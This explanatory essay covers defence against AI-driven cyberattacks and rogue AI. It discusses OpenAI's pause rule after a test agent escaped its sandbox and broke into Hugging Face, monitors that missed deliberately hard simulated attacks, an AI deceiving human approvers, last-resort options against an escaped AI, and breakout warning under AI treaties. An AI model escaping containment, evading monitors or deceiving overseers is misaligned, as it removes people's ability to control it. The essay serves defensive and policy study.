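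MalwareTech recommends "assumed-breach" drills, in which a friendly team starts with a workstation or an employee's login and tries to reach a real attacker's goals, such as stealing data or locking the whole network for ransom. He warns that testers who try to win by any means prepare a company for unlikely attacks. An owner could use the same drills to time the reserve, from the first alert to the first isolated machine. Holding some of them at weekends without notice would be sensible, given what happened at Hugging Face.

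Technical drills leave out the senior decision-makers. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise, which RAND ran four times, in which participants played the president's senior national security advisers and had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Such an exercise can show how long the decision takes, but it provides little evidence about whether the system the participants choose would start.

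Access is the easiest part to arrange early. An owner whose agent has no accounts on the day of an attack would be worse off than Hugging Face, which had no vetted model of its own ready in July. The owner can create the accounts in advance, leave them disabled and name the people who may enable them. OpenAI is now deciding on a similar list for its own incidents, including who may pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart.

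An owner can also activate a reserve in one place, or for one kind of action, before trusting it with the rest. Under the earlier rule, this can justify skipping a test that would otherwise be worth waiting for. In the example's slower attack, an untested agent had a 5% chance of bringing down all 10,000 machines, an average loss of 500, while waiting for the test would lose only 240. Now suppose that all the attacked machines are in one department with 500 machines. If the owner activates the untested agent only there, the same fault would bring down an average of 25 machines, far fewer than the 240 lost by waiting. The agent can start work in that department while staff test it for use elsewhere.

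The same move fails if the attack is spread evenly across the company, because that department would lose only about 12 machines during the test, fewer than the 25 lost to the fault on average. The calculation also assumes that a fault in one department stays there.

Software for this kind of control exists, though it is designed to stop agents. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account by blocking the credentials the agent needs. The owner of a standby reserve could use the same levels to switch it on gradually and to switch off any part that misbehaves.

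### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

Preparation makes little difference if nobody acts on the alarm. OpenAI's staff saw real warning signs in May and June but let the tests continue. Because of this, the company changed its procedure for when people are unsure after the July intrusion.

AI monitors now check the reasoning and actions of OpenAI's agents for signs such as deception, sabotage or attempts to get around safeguards. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after such activity surfaces. The most severe alerts page a responder at any hour, who may end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams cannot conclusively rule the alert a false alarm within 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

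The rule makes pausing the default unless an alert is a false alarm. The alert of 27 June was not, so under the new rule responders should have paused the run two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. On 19 July, the deadline would have been about 12:33, about five hours before responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. Staff could still get around the rule by classifying behaviour they consider harmless as a false alarm, which is roughly the mistake they made in June.

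The pause still depends on people. OpenAI is working on a way to end a test when nobody answers the page, and on tools that would let responders stop all tests or agents of a given type at once. Its eventual goal, according to Axios, is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

A deadline for clearing alerts helps only if the monitoring raises an alert. Anthropic tested its monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks designed to be hard to spot. The monitor missed 20 of them every time and caught only 8 every time. The test accompanied an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and used deliberately difficult attacks, so the monitor may do better in ordinary use. The results still suggest that a company that clears every alert within 30 minutes could miss much of what a careful agent does.

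OpenAI can use such a strict default because pausing an experiment only delays research. A hospital that paused every system it couldn't clear in half an hour would harm patients. Other defenders could adopt a narrower version in which an uncleared alert isolates one machine or locks one account. Activating an autonomous agent by default is harder to justify, because the agent could do damage that switching it off wouldn't undo.

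### Making the attack take longer

The measures described so far shorten mobilization time. MalwareTech thinks defenders should focus on slowing the attacker instead, and his arithmetic about repair times shows why. If staff need 20 minutes to analyse an alert and 30 to repair the damage, they finish in 50. Instant analysis would cut this to 30 minutes, but the average intruder needs only 29 to reach another machine. If a better-built network doubled the intruder's time to 58 minutes, the same staff would finish eight minutes before the intruder reached another machine, without any new AI.

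The measures he recommends are old and mostly cheap. When a technician logs in to a Windows machine remotely, the machine may keep a scrambled copy of the password in memory, and an intruder who steals that copy can often use it as if it were the password. Credential Guard moves such secrets into a separate compartment that the rest of the system can't read. Another Windows feature, LAPS, gives every machine its own administrator password, so a password stolen from one machine doesn't work on the others. Companies can also separate their networks by blocking direct connections between office computers, which most never need. This forces an intruder to take a longer route. Administrators who control the whole network should never log in to ordinary employees' machines, where an intruder may be waiting.

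Each barrier also gives defenders another chance to notice the attack. If an intruder has to cross four barriers and has a 30% chance of setting off an alarm at each, the chance of at least one alarm is 76%. Barriers therefore slow the attack and also help defenders start responding sooner. This calculation assumes the alarms are independent, which they may not be, since an intruder who knows how to get past one quietly can probably get past the next in the same way.

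MalwareTech would automate only the simplest response, which is to disconnect the machine and lock the account when security software detects password theft. He accepts the occasional false alarm because "you can't un-ransom a network". Such software is always on and has no goals of its own. It does a standby defender's first job in seconds, at least for the attacks it recognizes.

He also doubts that an AI defender would beat an AI attacker on equal terms. The attacker's agent gets immediate feedback on whether a step worked, while the defender's has to sort through far more data, work out where the intruder is and what it has stolen, and keep the business running and within the law as it responds. That seems right, and it is a reason to make the defender's job smaller before giving it to an agent.

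### The limits of hardening

Critics usually object that hardening is slow and uneven, and that attackers keep finding new flaws. The first two objections are hard to dispute. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns that "tech on the cheap" has left British organizations exposed to AI that uncovers old weaknesses, and predicts AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. According to Martin, the agency thinks established practice is still useful, but that AI has reduced the margin for error of organizations that neglect it. A well-run bank can harden its network in months, but a small council with one technician may never do it.

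OpenAI's repair in July is a rare measured example of how long a fix can last. Early attempts to reach the internet through the rebuilt package server failed, so the repair closed the old route. But agents were on the internet again nearly 47 hours after the rebuild, and the hacking tests had not been running for part of that time. OpenAI attributes the later escape to a separate, previously unknown flaw. It has since put two independent layers of network isolation around high-risk work, so that a single new flaw should not be enough to allow an escape.

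The Zero Energy result is more worrying because that network had no planted weakness. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected the network to hold "for a lot longer". The network's controls stopped a model released in July but failed against one released in September. Irregular's results on fully hardened targets suggest that better protection than Zero Energy's may still work for now.

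Nobody has measured how many hours any of these controls adds. A researcher could test Credential Guard, for example, by running the same agent on the same network with it on and off and comparing the times. For now, MalwareTech's advice is based mainly on experience with human attackers.

How far hardening can go in principle is also disputed. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, argue that even a superintelligence would have to obey the limits of computation, information theory and physics, so people could build safeguards that hold against it. The commentary *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* replies that people have already beaten many of these safeguards. Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, reached air-gapped computers (ones kept off every network), and a manipulated employee can give away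 any encryption key. The commentary adds that hardening the world's infrastructure could take years and that few decision-makers yet see the need. It still supports trying, because hardening would protect a target against anyone's AI, including one that a criminal runs from downloaded weights.

According to the commentary, a more promising RAND idea is to require several people to approve any use of a dangerous control. If an AI has a 20% chance of deceiving each of three people independently, its chance of deceiving all three is 0.8%. But a forged emergency that convinces the first person may well convince the other two, so the real chance would be higher. The approvals also slow the defender if mobilizing the reserve requires the same three people's consent.

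Separated networks create a similar conflict, because a reserve that protects the whole company has to get past the same barriers that stop an intruder. A master login would let the reserve through, but it would also let through an intruder who stole it. Placing a separate copy of the agent in each part of the network, with rights only there, avoids this but takes more preparation. With this setup, hardening and a reserve can support each other. A warm reserve needs about five hours, and hardening can provide that time by slowing the attack, even if it doesn't stop it completely.

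### Last resorts against a rogue AI

These measures assume that the fight takes place on networks their owners still control. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers what the United States could do if an AI had escaped human control, was spreading around the world and posed an imminent catastrophic threat. He covers only options with global reach that the country could conceivably use alone and at short notice.

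**Counter-AI.** Vermeer considers two kinds of counter-AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would search for and delete the rogue AI's copies. He classes both as tool AI, with their agency removed or restricted. But a program that breaks into machines and fights an adaptive opponent would have to choose many of its own actions, so keeping one on standby would be close to keeping an autonomous agent in reserve.

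Both kinds would need advanced hacking abilities. Vermeer thinks this is realistic, since a rogue AI with such abilities would presumably exist by then. He is less sure that a hunter/killer could both win and stay under human control, because the restrictions that keep it safe might make it lose to an unrestricted opponent. The hunter/killer's main advantage is that its owner can give it whole data centres, while the rogue has to steal computing power from scattered machines. In the doubling model, this is like starting with many copies. Computing power alone doesn't get it into a secured machine, though. Vermeer's digital vermin work only if the rogue hasn't closed the security holes it used to get in, and Weaver and Ellis found that ordinary attackers routinely close them.

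The case for building a counter-AI depends on what else could stop a rogue AI. *Option control* discusses the hypothesis that only another superintelligent agent can keep a superintelligent agent from gaining a decisive advantage. If that is true, a restricted counter-AI would be too weak, and an unrestricted one might become a second threat. Otherwise, people with good narrow tools may be able to stop a rogue AI without a counter-AI.

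Vermeer calls counter-AI highly speculative, and it could be ready at short notice only if somebody had built and tested it beforehand. Testing would be difficult because no one could rehearse at full scale on the real internet, and some harms might appear only at that scale, as Welchia's did. Counter-AI could slow or crash uninvolved people's computers or, at worst, become a second AI out of control. A built-in off switch would help afterwards, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it first.

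**Shutting down the internet.** The quickest methods involve disrupting the systems that direct traffic. Networks announce to each other which addresses they can reach, and if the few very large providers at the core all withdrew their announcements, most of the internet would become unreachable. The US government would need control of nearly all of these providers at once, and most are probably based abroad.

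It might have more success with the domain name system, which turns web addresses and other names into the numbers that computers use. Twelve organizations operate the system's root servers, nine of them headquartered in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Even if it succeeded, many computers keep copies of recent answers, so Vermeer expects most lookups to fail only after about a day. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took less time than that. A capable AI could also store the numbers so that it didn't need lookups.

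Physically disconnecting the internet is not feasible. It has more than 1,000 exchange points, over 600 active or planned undersea cables, and many private links. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and key groups of cables would disrupt a significant majority of traffic, but a thorough disconnection would require thousands of people at hundreds of sites. Any of these methods would also disrupt payments, emergency services, industrial controls and military communications. They would contain the rogue AI without removing it, and people would have to find it without the internet.

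**Electromagnetic pulse.** A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the earth creates a pulse that can destroy electronics on the ground. This is the option whose main component, the weapons, already exists. It is also the least predictable, and nobody can find out how well it would work without carrying it out. Vermeer estimates that one explosion produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. A windowless building with metal walls cuts the pulse's field strength to a tenth, and large data centres may have similar protection.

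The pulses could wreck power grids across whole countries, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that using the pulses may not be viable.

| Option | Could it be ready at short notice? | What it would damage |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-AI | Only if somebody had built and tested it beforehand | Other people's computers, and possibly human control of the counter-AI itself |
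| Internet shutdown | Partly, through the domain name system, with about a day's delay | Payments, emergency services, industry and military communications |
| Electromagnetic pulse | The weapons exist, but perhaps not enough of the right kind in the right places | Power grids and electronics over huge areas, with a risk of nuclear war |

Vermeer judges counter-AI more likely to work than an internet shutdown or an electromagnetic pulse, and suggests using it first and then shutting down the internet. The order matters because a shutdown would also cut the owner's connection to its own agents, and a pulse could destroy the data centres they run on.

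If people know which machines the rogue AI is using, he thinks cutting the power to a data centre or a region would probably be better. He also argues that planning with other countries before a crisis would make better options available. One candidate is a proposal made in 2024 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for chips that stop working without a valid licence. According to Axios, versions of the technology exist, but manufacturers would have to harden it against tampering, and the countries with access to advanced chips would have to agree to build it into all of them.

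## Whether warning of another actor's breakout would come in time

Vermeer's last resorts and a reserve AI would all work better if governments had longer to prepare them. In the typical case worked out earlier, a reserve in cold storage needs 31 days before it can start isolating machines. A month of strategic warning would therefore give its owner time to have it running when the attack begins. Breakout is the move from known or permitted AI to a dangerous autonomous capability. Whether a month of warning is realistic depends on how long the other side's breakout takes and how soon anyone notices it.

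### A year away from a bomb

The practice of measuring that interval comes from nuclear diplomacy. In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its nuclear programme. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), Iran could keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride (the gas that centrifuges enrich) enriched to 3.67%. A bomb needs uranium enriched to about 90%. With that stock and the enrichment capacity the deal allowed, Iran's breakout time, the time it would have needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon, was at least a year. The agreement does not mention this figure.

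Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* points out that the breakout estimate covered only the time Iran needed to produce enough enriched uranium gas for one bomb, and that Iran would still have had to design and build the bomb. The estimate therefore made the danger look closer than it was. It also covered only the plants that Iran had declared, so it could have missed a breakout at an undeclared plant altogether.

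The Carnegie Endowment (2021) describes the year as a year's warning, but the two are equal only if inspectors notice the breakout on its first day. If B is the breakout time and L is the delay before anyone notices, the remaining warning is

W = B − L

assuming that the attack comes as soon as the capability is ready. If a breakout takes a year and inspectors discover it after two months, other governments have ten months left. If it takes a week and inspectors need eight days, they have nothing.

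Iran went from the first situation to something like the second. The United States left the deal in 2018. Iran began to exceed the limits in July 2019 and ended the deal's special monitoring in February 2021, according to Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production*. An April 2026 version of the report quotes a US official's March 2022 estimate that Iran needed as little as one week to break out. In May 2025 the Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated the time at "probably less than one week". Returning to the old limits would not have restored the full year, because Iran would have kept what it had learned about running better centrifuges.

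For more than three years, Iran was about a week away from having enough material for a bomb but did not build one. A short breakout time shows what an actor could do soon, but not whether or when it will. If an owner raised a reserve AI's readiness because a rival's breakout time had become short, the owner might have to keep the AI at that level for years.

### What carries over to AI

AI chips and uranium centrifuges both depend on specialized equipment that few companies can make. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the bottlenecks in the supply of advanced AI chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, three firms make the fast memory, and the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all the advanced processors. Centrifuge parts have more suppliers, so governments could in principle track new AI chips more closely than they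 tracked Iran's purchases. But millions of AI chips already exist, and no agreement obliges their owners to declare them.

Progress in AI can also speed itself up, because a better model can help its owner write code, run experiments and build the next model, whereas a stock of enriched uranium doesn't make centrifuges spin faster. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading developer's progress from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months, and the developer is halfway along Gan's capability scale only after about 15. An outsider who measured progress perfectly and raised the alarm at the halfway mark would have about three months left. The numbers are assumptions, several of them taken from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, but in any model where AI speeds up AI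 research, progress will similarly be concentrated near the end.

The biggest difference from nuclear breakout is that people can copy models. A country that wants a bomb has to enrich its own uranium or get it from somebody else, who then no longer has it. Somebody who steals a copy of a finished model skips the chip purchases, the construction and the training, and the victim may not notice the theft.

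Publishing a model's weights has a similar effect after a delay. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months in hacking ability. The gap was 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The recent gap is four months on short hacking tasks, as mentioned earlier, and seven months on simulated networks, where GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, got about as far as a model from the previous November.

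AISI treats this gap as time for defenders to prepare. It is useful as warning because companies announce new models publicly, so defenders can learn of them without spying, and even four months is ample time for the typical owner to prepare. But AISI cautions that the result does not predict how soon open models will match the large jumps of April 2026. The tests also covered only hacking, and the gap gives no warning of an attack by someone who already has a closed model.

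### The signs in the order they appear

An actor that builds its own system from scratch leaves more traces, starting with its chip purchases. Researchers count chips in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100.

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Some of the missing chips are in China despite American export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's computing power.

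A buyer who needs a new building for the chips may order them a year or more before using them, so a purchase could give long warning. But evidence of purchases tends to come late. In September 2026, C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, published procurement records showing that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 diverted shipments from 2023 to 2025. The public learned of these deals between about eight months and three years after they happened, though intelligence agencies may have known sooner. Even an early report would not show what a buyer wanted the chips for.

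Construction is easier to see. In a sample of large American sites, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) found that builders took, or were projected to take, between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt of power, about as much as a million American homes use. The shortest time was for xAI's Colossus 2, which the company expected to build in 12 months. Smaller sites can go up faster, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) gives about four months as the fastest build of a frontier facility so far. A finished roof is a useful milestone because Epoch AI normally assumes the owner will need 150 days from that point to install the equipment and start operating. Low-resolution satellites pass about every three days, but clouds can block the view and sharp pictures are less frequent.

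Analysts studying satellite images mainly look for cooling equipment, which is large and has to stand outside, because they cannot see the chips. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of two sites, in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee, with the companies' announcements and finds some discrepancies. This is a good reason to use satellites, since a government that relied on press releases could think a rival's schedule was faster or slower than it really was.

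Satellites detect large data centres more reliably than small ones. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, they can still pick out most sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw 10 megawatts and need big water-cooled chillers. A site a tenth as large has the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a shipping container. In one small study, a program that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that. Finding a site can also be harder than recognizing it. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI said it could easily overlook sites of under 100 megawatts if no news story or database mentioned them.

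An actor with existing data centres may not need to build anything. It can move chips from paying customers to training a new model, and the building will look the same from above. Epoch AI acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal who is using the computers. A large training run typically lasts weeks or months, which would be enough warning to mobilize some reserves if outsiders knew about the run from the start. To know that, they would need inspectors, access to the operator's records or a source inside the company.

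Training also needs fewer chips over time as methods improve. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, published a draft treaty called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It assumes that the number of chips needed to reach a given ability falls to about a third each year. If a dangerous model needs 100,000 H100-equivalents now, it would need about 11,000 in two years and 3,700 in three. In a little over two years, the project would fit into a site too small for satellites to recognize reliably. The treaty would slow this trend by restricting research on better methods, but nobody has tried to enforce such a rule.

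After training ends, the developer's own staff start using the model, which may leave no outward sign. The unreleased model that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 had broken into Hugging Face before outsiders learned what it could do. OpenAI voluntarily warned about GPT-6 Astra's abilities 27 days before releasing it, but a government with a secret programme would presumably keep quiet. People are the best sources of warning at this stage. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews by international inspectors, and rates them as highly feasible within a year. Their timing is unpredictable, because whistleblowers speak up when they are ready, which may be months after the model is in use.

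The last event is someone switching on a finished system. Loading a terabyte from storage takes minutes or hours, and a system in hot standby needs only a change of permissions. The chips were already drawing power for some other job, and the attack may need only a few of them. In the earlier example, a campaign against 1,000 networks cost $168,000 in computing at the price of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs, and that much computing would hardly show up among the ordinary work of a large data centre. A rival could therefore switch on its own standby system with almost no outward sign, and the first evidence would probably be the attack.

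Of the lead times the table gives for the warning signs, only the construction times are based on records of real projects. The others are judgements, and all of them assume that somebody notices the sign at once.

| Sign | Lead time before use | Why outsiders may miss it | Enough for a reserve that needs 31 days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | A year or more for a new site | Smuggling comes to light late | Yes |
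| Construction and power | 4 months to 3.6 years, plus training | The site is small or hidden, or already exists | Yes |
| A large training run | Weeks to months | It looks like ordinary computing | Often |
| Internal use of a new model | Days to months | Only insiders know | Sometimes |
| Switching on a finished system | Minutes to hours | There is almost nothing to see | No |

Early signs, such as chip purchases, are the weakest evidence of intent, since most people who buy chips want to run a business. Later signs would be stronger evidence, but they are harder to see and leave less time to respond.

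If two rivals both keep autonomous systems in reserve, each is always a few hours from using one, much as Iran was always a week from having enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb. Any strategic warning would have come while the rival was building its system, and there may be no second warning before the attack. An owner therefore gains little by keeping its own system in cold standby and waiting for a sign. It has to keep the system warm for as long as the rival's exists, despite the cost and risk.

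### How large a secret project could be

Governments could improve on this by agreeing to count chips and inspect data centres. The remaining worry would be a project inspectors don't know about. Published estimates of its size depend heavily on the cooperation inspectors can expect.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, contains the most developed estimate. In it, the United States and China agree to share control of the chip supply and to move nearly all existing chips into data centres that both can inspect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who helped with the scenario's text, reports that the two countries could track down about 98.5% of existing chips. The hidden 1.5% would take more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself rapidly.

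A reader's comment under *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the underlying estimate that a competent Chinese effort started a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States clear evidence of it. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The scenario's covert project is smaller, with about 500,000 of the world's roughly 200 million in 2029.

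The secret project is slow because it has so few chips. If half the world's computing power goes into AI research, as the scenario assumes, the rest of the world has about 200 times as much for research as the secret project. A member of the team explains in the same discussion that the plan holds back research on methods but lets the number of chips grow because methods can leak to a secret project and chips cannot. The reader who quotes the estimate asks what would stop the secret project from rediscovering the methods everyone else has agreed not to use. The question is fair, since even a small team might find them. The team's researchers say that many of them had different intuitions about covert projects and that they are still very uncertain.

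Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would have been roughly 4% of the world's total at the end of 2025, compared with the scenario's 1.5%. The comparison is a little unfair because smuggled chips aren't necessarily hidden. Many are probably in ordinary Chinese data centres, where inspectors would find them on their first visit. But the gap shows how much the 1.5% estimate depends on China letting inspectors in.

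An actor might hide a large data centre underwater or underground. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that an underwater site could support training runs with 100,000 H100-equivalents, the size of the world's leading data centre in mid-2024, but only under demanding conditions. Heat sensors would seldom find such a site once it was running, but underwater microphones might, and maintenance visits could give it away. Mines and other underground sites are much easier to maintain and to build in secret, but they may be easier to detect once they are built. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers could supply. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors also use the records of companies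 that supply data centres, since a secret site needs many specialized parts besides chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal, but that nobody could fully rule one out.

A secret project could also spread its chips over many small sites and connect them through the internet. MIRI's draft treaty requires owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, so an evader might run thousands of clusters just below the limit. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) simulates this by extrapolating from published experiments to sizes nobody has tried. It finds that the loophole is real and proposes closing it with a second limit of 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory per cluster. This would nearly double the evader's costs and require five times as many sites, tens of thousands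 in all. Technicians would have to visit every site, and any of the technicians could report it.

MIRI concludes that such a network would be very unlikely to stay secret. That seems right for a world where the treaty is in force, most chips are registered and whistleblowers have legal protection, but none of this exists yet. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on research, some of them aimed at covert projects, but they can't give any warning until governments build them.

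An open breakout may be more dangerous than a secret one. The researcher Tom Davidson criticizes Plan A for piling up "dry tinder", his term for the huge stock of chips that the agreement keeps away from the most dangerous research. If the agreement collapsed, the chips' owners could quickly redirect them to that research. Everyone would notice, so L would be close to zero, but B might be short too.

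### How much breakout time would be enough

Treaties usually let a member leave after giving notice, which guarantees the others a minimum warning if that member follows the rules. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* suggests that the remaining members should at least have time to stay ahead of the one that leaves, and compares the notice period with construction times. The fastest build takes four months, so a member without enough data centres could not build one within a three-month notice period. But a member that already has enough could start training on the day it leaves, or earlier if it cheats.

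A proposal published online in September 2026 would design an AI pause around breakout time, as negotiators designed the Iran deal. It would set the limit on permitted AI low enough that a skilled, well-funded team would need two to three years to reach dangerous abilities. The author considers an AI dangerous if it can fully take over its own improvement or help people carry out attacks with biological weapons.

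The author mainly wants to be sure of one year, a somewhat arbitrary figure by the author's own admission, so that slow institutions have time to react. Any time beyond that is a margin for error, because progress in AI is so hard to predict. It would be tolerable if an estimated three years turned out to be one, but not if an estimated one year turned out to be four months. The authorities could lower the limit later if someone published a more efficient training method or released a powerful open-weight model.

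The target is very demanding. The author believes that full self-improvement is only one to two years away at the current pace, so the pause would have to undo some existing progress. The proposal therefore suggests destroying the weights of the strongest models. But nobody can recall an open-weight model, and the best of them trail the strongest models by only 4 to 7 months in hacking ability. If the gap is similar for other abilities, destroying every better model would add only about half a year to the breakout time. Most of the remaining increase would have to come from strict limits on how many chips anyone may hold.

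Gan's model suggests that even a successful pause would lose some of its protection each month. It has a leader that pauses and a follower, six months behind, that secretly continues. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by copying what the leader has already done. If its own research moves at a constant speed a, the gap at the start is G, and copying closes a share δ of the remaining gap each month, the follower catches up after

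T = (1/δ) · ln(1 + δG/a)

months. Copying gets slower as the gap closes, because less is left to copy. In Gan's example about four-fifths of the follower's initial progress comes from copying, and it needs 12 months to make up a six-month lead.

In the full model, both sides can keep adding chips during the pause. The gap in ability stays the same while both comply, but a follower that starts cheating later has more chips to use. After a year of pause it needs 8.6 months to catch up, and after two years 5.7. A monitoring system that takes ten months to discover cheating would be barely fast enough at the start of the pause and too slow a year later. A follower with as many chips as the leader would need only 4.4 months, even if it started cheating when the pause began.

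Gan then asks how much monitoring would persuade both countries not to cheat. With the example's payoffs, a chance of about 32% of catching a cheat in time is enough at the start, because the penalty for being caught is so large. This would poorly serve an owner who needs warning, since about 68% of secret breakouts would still go unnoticed until too late. More monitoring would help, but each country will accept only as much as its gains from the agreement justify. The last column below is derived from Gan's numbers for the most monitoring that both would accept.

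| Start of cheating | Time the follower needs to catch up | Chance of catching it in time |
|---|---|---|
| At the start of the pause | 12 months | 49% |
| After 12 months | 8.6 months | 38% |
| After 24 months | 5.7 months | 27% |

In this example the two countries can sustain cooperation only for the first 18.9 months, so the agreement would already have failed by the last row. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that period to 31.8 months. Gan presents the payoffs as illustrations, without evidence, so the exact percentages mean little. Also, in the model, the harm is being overtaken. The leader still reaches the final level first once it resumes work, so the follower's breakout matters only if a temporary lead is dangerous in itself. It probably is for an attack on computer networks, because the attacker can use the lead immediately.

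### Information or warning

Monitoring can also detect a breakout, but too late. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size. Daley argues that inspectors who discover a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model have provided "information, not a warning". In the formula, L is then greater than B. Destroying the data centre at that point would not destroy the copies.

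Daley proposes collecting evidence during training, through tamper-evident records that the chips produce continuously. Inspectors would need a fast procedure for challenging anything suspicious, and both sides would agree in advance on the consequences. This would move discovery from the end of a training run to its first days or weeks. It would do nothing about a model that already exists, and Daley notes that developers can now add abilities to a model without another large training run, by letting it reason for longer.

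Better monitoring can make states less willing to accept it, because the records that reveal a forbidden run may also reveal how a laboratory organizes its work, which sites serve the military and how quickly the country can mobilize its computing power. As AI gets better at analysing data, the other government can learn more from the same records, including old ones it has stored. A government that fears this will hand over less. The other government is then less sure that nobody is cheating, and its domestic critics demand stricter inspections, which makes the first government more worried about spying.

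The history of nuclear testing gives some support to this. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, partly because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. They failed to agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that required inspections. Daley acknowledges that other disagreements remained.

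A standby capability would make this problem worse. An inspector who can confirm that a reserve AI is switched off has probably also learned where it runs and how its owner would start it, which is what an attacker would most want to know. The owner would therefore have good reason to refuse inspection, and the rival would then have to assume that the AI is running.

Gan and Daley seem to disagree about whether better monitoring helps because they consider different drawbacks. Gan counts the money and effort that monitoring takes but explicitly leaves out the secrets it exposes, which are Daley's concern. In Gan's model, reducing that money and effort therefore always extends cooperation. Methods that prove a single fact about a chip's work and reveal nothing else would satisfy both. Researchers have reduced such leaks in a few narrow tasks, but Daley considers it unproven that they could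 do so against a hostile state. Daley's argument also assumes that both countries want mutual warning. A country that expects a short lead to become permanent would rather keep its rival uninformed.

### If AI speeds up AI research

All these lead times hold only if research continues at roughly its present speed. If AI speeds up research, a breakout will take less time, but outsiders may need just as long to notice it. Suppose a breakout takes 12 months today and outsiders always need 3 months to discover it. If research runs s times as fast, they get 12/s − 3 months of warning. That is 9 months at today's speed, 3 if research doubles in speed, 1 if it triples and none if it quadruples.

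In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed it down. Earlier, the author who expected it soonest had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The update also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory.

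This undermines the group's reassuring estimate about secret projects. In Plan A, the two countries reach their deal in 2029, about a year before AI can automate the engineering work of AI research. In the discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*, a team member says covert projects become much more worrying if the deal starts at or after that point. If the November forecast is right, a 2029 deal would come well after AI can automate this work, and it would be unsafe to assume that the hidden chips would need a decade.

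Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own progress in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and its internal measure of ability had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed one new model's unusually strong result to more computing power and organizational investment. In late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported. The October report is better evidence because it is based on measurements. But his later remark could reflect newer models, and another company's research may be speeding up even if DeepMind's was not.

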